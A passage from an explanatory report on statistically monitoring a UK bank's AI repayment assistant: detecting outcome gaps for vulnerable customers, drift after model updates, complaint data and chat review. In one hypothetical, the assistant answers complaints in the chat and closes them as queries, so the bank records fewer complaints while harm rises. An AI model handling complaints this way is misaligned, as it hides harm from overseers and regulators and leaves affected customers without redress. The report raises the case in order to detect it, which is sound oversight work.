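| Customers with health conditions | 1,000 | 3.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Recently bereaved customers | 200 | 7.9 points | 27.5 points |

If bereaved customers had the average failure rate, about 40 of the 200 plans would fail. A gap of 7.9 points would mean about 16 more failures. If their true failure rate were 25%, a test on one year's plans would have only about a four in ten chance of detecting the five-point gap. A monthly test would be even less likely to detect it, and with only 17 bereaved customers a month, the formula itself becomes unreliable.

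A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group is therefore weak evidence that the group is well served. The bank could combine three years of data to reduce the detectable gap for bereaved customers to about 4.6 points, but the assistant may have changed several times in those years. Reading the files of all 40 bereaved customers whose plans failed may also reveal a problem that no test on 200 people would detect.

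### Checking many groups

If the bank tests each of 20 groups every month at the 5% level, it should expect 20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year even if no group really differs from the rest. In any one month, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the tests are independent. Staff who investigate a dozen gaps caused by chance may stop taking the alarms seriously.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 240 tests a year, each gap would need a p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance) below about 0.02%. The chance of any false alarm in the year would then be at most 5%. But the multiplier in the formula would rise from 2.8 to about 4.6, which would raise the smallest detectable gap in one month's vulnerable customers from 6.5 points to about 10.5, so the bank would miss more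 real problems.

A less strict method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the share of alarms that are false. Each month the bank ranks its 20 p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5% for the twentieth. It finds the largest p-value that falls below its limit, then flags that group and every group ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged groups will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend related methods for cases where many monitors run at once and results keep arriving.

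The bank could also wait until a gap appears two months in a row before treating it as real. Two false alarms in a row for the same group would happen less than once a year across all 20 groups. The delay is tolerable for a modest gap, but not if a transcript shows the assistant ignoring someone who says he can't afford food.

### When the mix of customers changes

The failure rate may change over time because the mix of customers changes. Suppose 75% of the bank's customers are in work and 15% of their plans fail, while 25% are out of work and 35% of theirs fail. The overall rate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 35% = 20%. If a recession raises the share out of work to 35%, the overall rate rises to 22%, or 800 more failures a year. This happens even though the assistant serves each kind of customer as well as before.

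The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the economy improves and only 15% of customers are out of work, but a change to the assistant raises both failure rates by 2 points, to 17% and 37%. The bank's overall rate is then 0.85 × 17% + 0.15 × 37% = 20%, which is unchanged even though both kinds of customer are doing worse.

To separate the two effects, the bank can apply this year's failure rates to last year's mix of customers, a method called standardisation. In the second example this gives 0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 37% = 22%, which shows the decline. Standardisation can adjust only for characteristics the bank has recorded. If customers' rents have risen and the bank has no record of rents, the figure will still include the effect of the rise.

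Dolin and colleagues use standard names for the two kinds of change. In covariate shift, as in the recession, the people or inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In concept drift, people with the same characteristics begin to have different outcomes. Concept drift is more worrying for the bank, but it doesn't prove that the assistant is at fault, since higher rents would also produce it.

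### Characteristics the bank does not know

Banks rarely know their customers' ethnicity and often do not know whether a customer is disabled. The FCA found that only 4 in 10 vulnerable customers had disclosed their needs to their provider, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty Newsflash* (2025). Embarrassment was one reason for not disclosing them.

If the same were true of the bank, the 4,000 customers it records as vulnerable would be 40% of the 10,000 who are, and the other 6,000 would be hidden among the 36,000 it treats as not vulnerable. If 24.5% of the hidden customers' plans also failed, the rate for the remaining 30,000 customers would be 18.5%, and the true gap would be 6 points instead of 5. But the hidden customers may do worse because the bank doesn't know to help them. If 30% of their plans failed, the rate would be 27.8% for all vulnerable customers and 17.4% for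 everyone else. The true gap would then be over 10 points, but the bank's records would still show 5.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Simmons & Simmons report that customers who had disclosed tended to have better experiences, and Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025) reports that 58% of them felt their firm had taken action to provide the support they needed. But people may also find it easier to confide in a firm that already treats them well, so disclosure may not have caused the better experiences.

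Firms do not have to collect new data on protected characteristics such as race, disability and religion, according to *Vulnerable customers*, an article on the Duty. But the FCA expects them to use the data they already hold to monitor outcomes, where possible and within data protection law.

UK law treats data on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation as special category data, which a firm may use only if it meets one of several extra conditions. One of these, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, covers monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. A firm relying on it may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person. The bank could therefore use a survey to learn that disabled customers' plans fail more often, but it would need to meet another condition, such as explicit consent, to use someone's survey answer to offer them more time.

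A voluntary survey is often the best source. If 4,000 customers answered and 600 said they were disabled, the bank could detect a gap of about 5 points between them and the other respondents. But the customers in the most difficulty may be the least likely to reply.

**Inferred characteristics.** Software can also infer vulnerability from what customers say. The law firm Linklaters notes that the FCA cited an AI tool that reviews call recordings for signs of vulnerability as an example of good practice. An inference that somebody is ill can count as health data, so inferring a characteristic doesn't avoid the legal limits.

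It also introduces errors. Suppose a tool correctly flags 80% of the 10,000 vulnerable customers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 30,000. It would flag 11,000 people, including 3,000 who were not vulnerable, and miss 2,000 who were. If the true failure rates were 24.5% for vulnerable customers and 18.5% for the rest, the measured rates would be about 22.9% for flagged customers and 18.9% for unflagged customers, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 6.

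That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to how customers fare. A tool that looks for words such as "anxious" may miss people who write briefly or in a second language, and those people may also be the ones who misunderstand their plans. The FCA's *A pilot study into bias in natural language processing* examined word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and warned that they can encode bias against demographic groups. Researchers can measure some of this bias and remove some of the bias related to gender and ethnicity, but Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the FCA found limits to current methods.

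A new tool for identifying vulnerable customers can appear to improve results. Suppose the bank moves 2,000 milder cases into its vulnerable group, and 22% of their plans fail. The failure rate falls from 24.5% to 23.7% for vulnerable customers and from 19.5% to 19.4% for everyone else. Both rates improve, although no customer's outcome has changed. When the bank changes how it identifies a group, it should report results under the old and new definitions for at least one full cohort.

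### Differences in insurance and mortgage prices

The FCA has had to work around missing data in its own research. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues studied whether people in areas with more residents from minority ethnic backgrounds paid more for car insurance. Because insurers had told the FCA that they did not collect data on ethnicity, the researchers matched 6.1 million policies to census data on small areas of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

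The unadjusted differences were large. In Luton, where 43% of residents were from minority ethnic backgrounds, the difference was almost £300. The researchers then adjusted for expected claims costs (insurers' own estimates of what each policy would cost them in claims), age, type of area and details of the policy. This left a much smaller difference compared with a hypothetical area whose residents were all white:

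| Place | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Difference left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, had earlier found a £307 difference among 20,495 people who had received debt advice. It knew each person's ethnicity, which the FCA researchers did not, but it had no data on claims or location. Much of the gap between £307 and £28 is probably because the two analyses adjusted for different factors, though they also covered different people.

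Adjusting for expected claims costs is reasonable, because insurers may charge more for higher risks. But these estimates come from insurers' models. If the models overestimated the risk in some areas, the adjustment would hide overcharging there. To check for this, Barakov and colleagues compared expected costs with actual costs. The difference was broadly constant across areas, except in the tenth with the highest minority ethnic shares, where it was slightly larger. They could not repeat the main analysis with actual costs, because 53% of those values were missing or zero. The area data also can't show whether two neighbours of different ethnicity paid different prices.

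*An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2025) used data on individuals, linking the FCA's Financial Lives survey to its mortgage records by date of birth and postcode. The linked data covered 12,296 mortgages. The median interest rate was 0.10 percentage points higher for borrowers with a health condition than for others, or about £150 a year on a £150,000 loan.

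The researchers then trained a model to predict each interest rate from the type of mortgage, the borrower's finances, demographic characteristics and the Bank of England's base rate. In the model, having a health condition changed the predicted rate by about 0.014 percentage points, or £21 a year on the same loan. They concluded that the groups paid similar prices for the same kind of mortgage but tended to have different kinds. People with health conditions tended to pay lower upfront fees and higher interest, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether these borrowers had chosen this or had no better offer. The researchers had no credit scores and saw only the mortgages people took out, so they could not rule out problems with access to mortgages.

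Sample sizes limited both studies. The mortgage researchers combined conditions ranging from poor hearing to mental illness into one yes-or-no category, and neither study could reliably compare individual minority ethnic groups in its main analysis. Large samples, however, can make even very small differences statistically significant. For example, the mortgage study found that borrowers from minority ethnic groups paid 0.01 percentage points less interest than others, which is £15 a year on a £150,000 loan. A firm should decide how large a difference would matter to customers before it tests for one.

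The insurance study also suggests that the bank can safely adjust for customers' circumstances before the chat, but not for decisions the assistant made during it. Suppose vulnerable customers' plans fail more often because the assistant sets their payments too high. If the bank compares only customers with similar payments relative to income, the gap in failure rates will shrink or disappear, because the bank has adjusted for the assistant's mistake.

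### Control charts

A bank that looks at each month separately can overlook a small, lasting decline. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to notice. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s.

The bank could apply one to its early measure, the share of customers who miss at least one payment in their first three months, which is 20%. Suppose it wants to detect a lasting rise to 21%. Each month it subtracts 20.5% (halfway between the two rates) from the new cohort's rate and adds the result to a running total. The bank resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and investigates if it exceeds a limit, here 2 percentage points.

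| Monthly cohort | Missed a payment | Above or below 20.5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 20.9% | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 21.3% | +0.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 21.1% | +0.6 | 2.5 (alarm) |

No single month would have crossed a 22% threshold. With about 3,300 plans a month, the chart would take about five months on average to detect a lasting rise to 21%, compared with about 13 months for the threshold. Either method would raise a false alarm less than once every 20 years. The bank could run a separate chart for each large group, but it would have to allow for the number of charts.

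Checking a running total every day raises the chance of a false alarm, because a standard 5% test is designed for a single look. With ten evenly spaced looks at growing data, the chance is about 19%. "Anytime-valid" tests keep it at or below 5% however often the bank looks.

One such test works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is still 20%. The bank starts with an imaginary £1, multiplies it by 1.1 whenever a plan fails, and by 0.975 whenever one succeeds. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 1, so the bet is fair and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The bank therefore raises the alarm at £20. If the rate has risen to 22%, reaching £20 typically takes about 2,500 plans, less than a month's worth. At 21% the money would barely grow, so the bank would need a bet designed for smaller changes.

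*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested more elaborate monitors that allow a system to vary within a set range. The false-alarm rate was below the chosen level in all 90 cases where the system had not changed and all 58 where it had changed but stayed within the range. One design detected changes faster than a simpler alternative in 77.2% of the runs compared and slower in 5.0%, but the simpler one detected more of the changes overall. These tests do not show how well the monitors would work in a bank.

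### When the supplier updates the model

An update to the language model behind the assistant could change overnight how it treats customers. The bank should record the model version used for each plan, so that it can follow each version's customers as a separate cohort. By comparing one month's plans from before an update with one month's from after it, the bank could detect a change of about 2.7 percentage points in the failure rate, but only after waiting a year for the outcomes.

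In the meantime it can look for drift in what the assistant does, for example by comparing payments as a share of customers' spare income in plans made before and after the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Dolin and colleagues describe as a good general-purpose choice, finds the level at which the two sets of plans differ most. If 60% of the old plans took no more than half of the customer's spare income, but only 52% of the new ones did, the difference is 8 points. With 3,300 plans in each set, anything above about 3.3 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

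A significant change is not necessarily harmful. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change in the data, then testing for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance chosen in advance, and then identifying the groups it affects. The bank might tolerate a rise of 1 point in the failure rate overall, and a smaller rise for customers with health conditions if it has enough of them to detect it.

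The paper covers predictive medical models and deliberately excludes language models. Its tests still suit the bank's outcome measure, because a plan either fails or doesn't. They are harder to apply to the conversations, which the bank must first turn into numbers such as payment levels or the share of chats that reach a person. Delayed outcomes are a problem in both fields. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, so the bank can't copy an established practice from medicine.

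### What causes a gap

The 5-point gap between vulnerable and other customers is enough to require the bank to act, but not to show that the assistant caused it. Someone with a long illness may have less money to spare and a less predictable income, so the plan might have failed whoever arranged it. The assistant may have narrowed the gap if it was 8 points when staff agreed the plans, or widened it if it was 2. Barakov and colleagues similarly describe their analysis as "descriptive and not causal" because they could measure differences in risk between groups but not what caused them.

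The bank can still look for causes by checking when a gap appeared and which customers it affects. If it appears only among customers served by a new version of the assistant, that suggests the update caused it, especially if the assistant also began setting higher payments that month. A gap that was just as wide before the bank introduced the assistant suggests another cause. To test more directly how the assistant treats a group, the bank could give it pairs of invented customers who differ in only one characteristic.

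Equal failure rates are also ambiguous. The assistant may serve everyone equally badly, or it may have driven away the vulnerable customers who found the chat hardest, who would then be missing from the 40,000. In that case the bank would be comparing the most capable vulnerable customers with everyone else, and the two rates could match for that reason alone.

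## What complaints reveal and what they miss

Complaints can come from people the bank's cohorts leave out, including those who left the chat before agreeing a plan. They also arrive within days or weeks instead of after 12 months, and customers choose what to write about. But the number of complaints depends on much more than how many customers a firm has harmed.

### From dissatisfaction to redress

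The FCA's complaints rules, in the DISP (Dispute Resolution: Complaints) section of its Handbook, define a complaint broadly as an expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, spoken or written and justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer does not have to fill in a form or use the word "complaint". Someone who tells the repayment assistant that he can't sleep because it ignored what he said about his rent has probably made a complaint.

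The firm must investigate, and normally has eight weeks to send a final response that accepts the complaint, rejects it or offers redress without admitting fault. A customer who disagrees normally has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is a free alternative to the courts and decides what is fair and reasonable. An investigator makes an initial assessment, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Redress is often money, but for a complaint about a repayment plan it could also be lower payments or a corrected credit file.

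The Financial Ombudsman Service charges firms £680 for most cases, and still charges £500 when the firm wins a case brought by a professional representative, such as a claims management company. A bank may therefore pay a customer £100 to settle a complaint it considers groundless. The share of complaints a firm upholds reflects decisions like this as well as how often it was at fault.

### The published figures

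Firms report to the FCA every six months on how many complaints they received, what the complaints were about and how they dealt with them. The regulator publishes totals for the market, but it names only firms with at least 500 complaints in a six-month period or 1,000 in a year, according to the FCA's *Firm complaints data 2025 H2*. A few hundred complaints about one bank's AI assistant would be impossible to pick out from the bank's total.

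Under the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025), a single complaints return will replace five existing ones, and the first reporting period will run from January to June 2027. Firms will choose the category that best fits the main cause of each complaint, and the FCA will link the categories to the four Consumer Duty outcomes for its own use. A complaint that the assistant was both confusing and too expensive will therefore be recorded under only one category.

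Most firms will also report two figures on vulnerable customers. The first covers every complaint from someone the firm has identified as vulnerable, even if the vulnerability had nothing to do with the complaint. The second covers complaints about the firm's failure to consider or respond to a vulnerability. The FCA gives the example of a customer who had told the firm about their early-stage dementia and complained that the firm's language was too complex. The FCA will not publish either figure.

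The second figure should be especially useful for AI because it could show whether a system responds to what customers disclose. But a firm that tries harder to identify vulnerable customers will report more complaints from them.

### What reaches the ombudsman

In the most recent figures, the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) received 110,500 complaints between April and September, of which 74,900 were about banking and credit, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). That is more than half of the 199,000 it had forecast for the full year, a forecast given in A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026) reports the service's latest forecast for that year.

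| Period | New complaints | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 306,000 | 34% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | About 210,000 | 30% |
| April to June 2026 | 53,600 | 26% |

This table does not show that firms are treating customers better. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) explains that disputes over commission on car loans pulled down the latest uphold rate, because the cases it could close were ones the customers lost. Without those disputes, the rate was 30%. The service counts a case as upheld when it changes the outcome in the customer's favour, so a complaint about a bank's serious mistake would not count as upheld if the bank had already offered enough redress.

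New complaints also fell in large part because professional representatives brought fewer of them. These firms now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of cases that came through any kind of representative fell from 45% to 10%. Complaints about irresponsible and unaffordable lending, a category in which professional representatives had brought many of the cases, fell by far more than lending could have improved in a year. Credit Connect's *Financial Services complaints fall* puts them at 24,900 in July to September 2024 and 4,500 a year later, a drop of 82%.

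Even the ombudsman finds it hard to link complaints to the quality of service. In September 2026, three years after the Consumer Duty came into force, it told members of the House of Lords that it was too early to say whether the Duty had reduced complaints about home and travel insurance (Hughes, 2026, *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact*).

The ombudsman has published little about firms' use of AI. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the ombudsman's chief operating officer, writes that complaints about AI "remain low" but gives no number. He also warns that rigid automated systems might filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability.

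A low number of complaints about AI is weak evidence that it is serving customers well. Customers often don't know that a model made or shaped a decision, and those who do may care more about the result than about how it was reached. Someone whose plan was too expensive would probably complain about the payments, and nobody would count that as a complaint about AI.

### How complaints can fall while harm rises

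The number of complaints a firm records is a product of three things:

recorded complaints = harmed customers × share who complain × share recorded

Suppose the repayment assistant harms 2,000 of the bank's 40,000 customers (5%), for example by setting payments too high or ignoring an illness. This figure is separate from the 8,000 failed plans, since some plans would have failed whatever the assistant did, and some customers keep up plans that harm them. If 20% of those harmed complain and the bank records 90% of their complaints, it will have 360 on file.

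Now suppose harm rises to 8%. The same share of harmed customers complain, but many do so in the chat, where the assistant apologises, explains the plan again and closes the conversation as a query. As a result, the bank records only half of the complaints.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers harmed | 2,000 (5%) | 3,200 (8%) |
| Of these, complain | 400 (20%) | 640 (20%) |
| Complaints recorded | 360 (90%) | 320 (50%) |

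Harm has risen by 60%, but recorded complaints have fallen by 11%. If the bank assumed that it was still recording 90% of complaints, it would estimate from the 320 recorded that about 1,780 customers, or 4.4%, had been harmed. Its board might wrongly conclude that the assistant had reduced harm.

Complaints can go unrecorded without anyone intending it. An assistant that answers a worried customer politely is doing what its designers wanted, and an employee on the phone might also deal with a grumble without logging it. When the FCA consulted on the new return, one firm asked how to treat informal complaints that staff resolve without logging them. The FCA replied that its existing guidance was clear.

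Complaints can fall because customers have less to complain about. One small firm in the FCA review of outcomes monitoring found that routine queries were turning into complaints because customers got no updates and no one was responsible for their case. It began a weekly review that assigned unresolved queries to named staff. If complaints fell after that, it would be because the firm was handling queries better. The firm that added chat to its app is harder to judge, because some of the queries customers now raise there may meet the DISP definition of a complaint.

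The formula leaves out complaints from people the firm has not harmed. It also uses a single complaint rate for everyone, which can hide differences between groups. In the first case, for example, the assistant might harm 400 of the 4,000 vulnerable customers and 1,600 of the other 36,000. If 10% of the harmed vulnerable customers complain and 22.5% of the other harmed customers do, then at a 90% recording rate the bank logs 36 complaints from the first group and 324 from the second. That is 9 complaints per 1,000 customers in each group, although the harm rate is 10% among vulnerable customers and 4.4% among the rest.

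### Who stays silent

To complain, customers have to notice that something went wrong, blame the firm for it and think that complaining is worth the effort. People in arrears may not notice the problem, because they assume that a plan they can't afford is what they owe. Others may worry that a complaint will make the bank less patient with them.

Some people complain only if they have help. In *Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) Annual Plans and Budget 2026/27 Consultation*, the consumer organisation Which? told the ombudsman that it should closely monitor how the fall in professionally represented cases was affecting access to justice, particularly for the most vulnerable. The concern seems reasonable, though represented cases had been weaker on average. In 2024/25 the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld about 27% of complaints from professional representatives and 37% of those that customers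 brought themselves. Cases from other representatives, such as family and friends, also fell, from 5,700 in July to September 2025 to 3,700 in April to June 2026, although the fee does not apply to them.

Many people now ask a chatbot before deciding whether to complain. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults (Rose, 2026, *LeO*). In the past year, 22% had made or considered making a formal complaint about a regulated service, and 54% of that group had used an AI tool to help. Among those who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead.

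These percentages come from a small part of the sample. About 480 people had made or considered a complaint and about 260 had used AI, though not all of those used it to make the decision. The Legal Ombudsman also has no information on what advice the tools gave, so they may have discouraged hopeless complaints or good ones. Still, the survey suggests that AI can reduce the number of complaints as well as increase it.

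AI may also change who complains. Among people who had made or considered a complaint, 70% of under-35s had used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s. If AI helps younger customers complain and older customers don't use it, a bank that counts complaints will learn more about younger customers' problems than older customers'.

### Complaints that a language model wrote

The best data on AI-written complaints come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to companies and publishes many of them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints. Its statistical method estimates how much of a large body of text a language model wrote or substantially changed, without labelling each complaint. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the method wrongly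 attributed about 1.5% of the text to language models. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

The growth may have slowed because most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or because newer models write more like people and are harder to detect. Either way, a figure from August 2024 is probably too low for today. Use was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), and slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in those with more (17.4%). The Legal Ombudsman found that better-educated people in the UK were more likely to use AI, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since one compares areas and the other compares individuals.

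*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites observational and experimental evidence that companies were more likely to grant relief when customers had drafted their complaints with ChatGPT. If only the writing differs, the share of complaints that succeed partly measures how well customers write.

How a complaint is resolved also depends heavily on the company. Wang and colleagues found that 14.9% of the 176,942 complaints in their data on current and savings accounts ended with the company paying money. The company's identity predicted its response much better than the specific issue did, with strengths of association of 0.51 and 0.12 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One's rate was generally below 15% and later fell below 5%. Companies responded on time to 99% of the complaints, which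 is good evidence about process but little evidence of whether customers were treated fairly.

Harris describes a clear rise in customers using AI to write to the UK ombudsman. In a small sample, up to a third of replies to its initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-written. AI made some replies clearer, and it can help people with language difficulties explain what happened. Other replies cited laws or past decisions that did not exist. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

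The Legal Ombudsman found signs of AI in 51% of the complaint files it reviewed, but those signs included heavy use of bold text and legal references that staff could not substantiate, which some people also produce without AI. It reported that new complaints rose by 37% in 2025/26, to 14,259, but stressed that poor service still ultimately drove demand. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to The Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period in 2024. AI was one of several causes of that increase, alongside new rights for renters and greater awareness of existing ones.

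### Comparing one year with the next

The CFPB received 1.66 million complaints in 2023 and 3.19 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 6.6 million for 2025, 88% of which were about credit reporting. No plausible change in how companies treated people would explain a fourfold increase in two years.

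Much of the growth came from copied letters. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word. A quarter of all published complaints came from 204 letters. McKenna attributes many of them to "credit washers", people who dispute genuine debts to clean up their credit records. The copied letters are mostly templates rather than AI output, since a language model would tend to vary the wording. But anyone running such a scheme could use a model to word every letter differently, and a search for duplicates would then find nothing.

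In June 2026 the CFPB announced an overhaul of its complaint system to "restore integrity and utility", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). Campaigners had already objected to making it harder to complain, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the system a critical early warning for state regulators. Figures from before and after the overhaul will not be comparable. In the UK, the ombudsman says its latest half-year figures can't be compared with earlier ones either, because it changed its reporting periods. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) describes a new registration stage and new powers to dismiss cases, both of which could change the count again.

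Suppose the bank improves the repayment assistant, and the number of customers it harms falls from 2,000 to 1,600 in a year. Over the same year, AI makes complaining easier, and the share of harmed customers who complain rises from 20% to 30%. If the bank records 90% of complaints, it will log 432 instead of 360, an increase of 20%, even though the number of customers harmed fell by 20%.

Customers' use of AI to write complaints can also change the uphold rate. The rate will fall if AI helps more people make weak complaints, and rise if it helps people with strong complaints explain them. Comparing customers within the same month, such as those who dealt with the assistant and those who dealt with staff, is usually safer than comparing different months, because both groups have the same tools for writing complaints. The bank would still have to check that it records complaints equally well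 in each channel.

### Looking for the missing complaints

The bank can estimate the parts of the formula that it can't observe directly. To estimate how many complaints it failed to record, it can have trained staff apply the DISP definition to a random sample of chats. In the second case above, 320 complaints made to the assistant went unrecorded, or 8 in every 1,000 chats. Staff who read 5,000 chats would find about 40 of them, and the bank could then estimate that it had missed between 230 and 440 over the year. Software could search all 40,000 chats much more cheaply, but the bank would need to know how many complaints the software missed.

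Transcripts won't reveal customers who said nothing, so the bank has to contact a random sample of people who did not complain. It should ask about specific events, such as whether customers missed a rent payment to keep up the plan, because people who blame themselves may say they are satisfied. It could also ask those with a problem why they didn't complain.

In the first case, 1,640 (4.1%) of the 39,640 customers without a recorded complaint were harmed. In the second, 2,880 (7.3%) of 39,680 were. With 1,000 replies to each survey, the bank would expect to find about 41 harmed customers in the first case and 73 in the second, a difference too large to put down to chance. A modest survey would therefore detect the rise in harm that the complaint figures did not show.

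The main weakness is that people in difficulty may not reply. If harmed customers were half as likely as others to answer, the surveys would show 2.1% and 3.8%. Both figures would be far too low, but the rise would still be visible. The trend would mislead the bank only if the reply rates changed, for instance because the bank moved the survey from the phone to the same chat window that customers had found difficult.

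Repeat contact is easier to measure, and the bank can track it every week. The bank should count customers who come back about the same problem through any channel, since those who give up on the assistant often phone instead. One small firm in the FCA review combined several such signals in a tracker, which prompted action when complaints rose, the same root cause recurred or staff missed a sign of vulnerability.

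The bank should also watch how often the ombudsman overturns its decisions (the uphold rate). A high rate suggests, on an independent judgement, that the bank is rejecting complaints it should accept. But few cases reach the ombudsman, so the rate is imprecise. If 20 of the bank's customers went to the ombudsman about their plans and 6 won, the uphold rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%.

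### Harms that nobody thought to measure

Complaints are the bank's only measure that doesn't depend on someone having thought of the harm in advance. Suppose a woman writes that her former partner used her phone to agree a payment plan in her name. The chat looked normal and the payments arrive on time, so the bank's outcome measure counts the plan as a success. Her complaint may be the only way the bank will find out. This kind of harm is real, and *Shortchanged* (2024) searched CFPB complaints for financial abuse by intimate partners, which a lender would not normally measure.

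Complaints are better at revealing that a harm exists than at showing how common it is. Suppose a fault in the assistant harms only 10 customers in a year. If each has a 20% chance of complaining and the bank records 90% of complaints, it has about an 86% chance of recording at least one. If it records only half of complaints, the chance is still about 65%. No test on failure rates could detect a problem that affects 10 people in 40,000. The chance of recording a complaint is lower if whatever exposed those customers to the harm also makes them less likely to complain, as it might for someone whose partner reads her messages.

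A single complaint is useful only if somebody reads it and recognises that the problem is new. If the bank sorts complaints by main cause and reports only the totals, the woman's complaint might just be counted under "account administration". Another firm in the FCA review used complaints to address a more ordinary problem. It noticed that customers who had to post identity documents were waiting too long to withdraw their money, so it piloted electronic checks using several credit reference agencies. The pass rate for bank verification improved by 20%. Once the bank knows about a harm, it can search the other transcripts for similar cases and add the problem to the situations it tests before the next update.

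## Testing and grading the AI's conversations

The bank has a transcript of every chat, so it can look for problems without waiting for a complaint or a failed plan. Staff can read what the assistant wrote, or ask customers what they took it to mean. The bank can also send in people or software posing as customers, and have another AI model grade all 40,000 chats. In a year it might do the following:

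| Method | Coverage | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File review | 2,000 chats (5%) | Up to half an hour of staff time per chat | Misses rare problems; reviewers disagree |
| Comprehension test | A few hundred customers | Contacting customers | Those who reply are not typical |
| Mystery shopping | A few dozen chats | Trained shoppers and dummy accounts | Too few chats to estimate a rate |
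| Simulated customers | Thousands of chats, none of them real | Writing realistic cases | Customers are too polite and helpful |
| AI judge | All 40,000 chats | A sample that people have also graded | Misses some poor chats and flags some good ones |

### Reading the files

In a file review, a trained member of staff reads the transcript and answers a list of questions, such as whether the assistant asked about other debts and whether it responded when the customer mentioned an illness. Contact centres have long checked human agents this way, but reviewers typically cover less than 5% of calls (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*).

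The main obstacle is the time human review takes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people took 24 to 36 minutes to review each of 242 retail and telecoms conversations with voice assistants. At that pace, the bank would need 12 to 18 full-time reviewers to read all 40,000 chats, though typed chats should be quicker to review because they have no speech-recognition errors. A 5% sample would keep one reviewer busy for most of a year.

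A random sample of 2,000 is large enough to measure a common fault. If 11% of chats are poor, the estimate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure. But if a fault affects only 10 customers a year, the sample has a 60% chance of missing all of them.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts to rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa was 0.58. Experts agreed fairly well on whether the supporter had given unsolicited advice (0.69), but less well on whether they had demonstrated understanding (0.43).

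The bank should therefore ask reviewers about things they can point to in the transcript. "Did the assistant offer a transfer after the customer mentioned an illness?" will get more consistent answers than "Was the assistant understanding?" The bank should also have two reviewers grade some of the same files, so it can tell how much of a change in its scores comes from a change of reviewer.

### Asking customers what they understood

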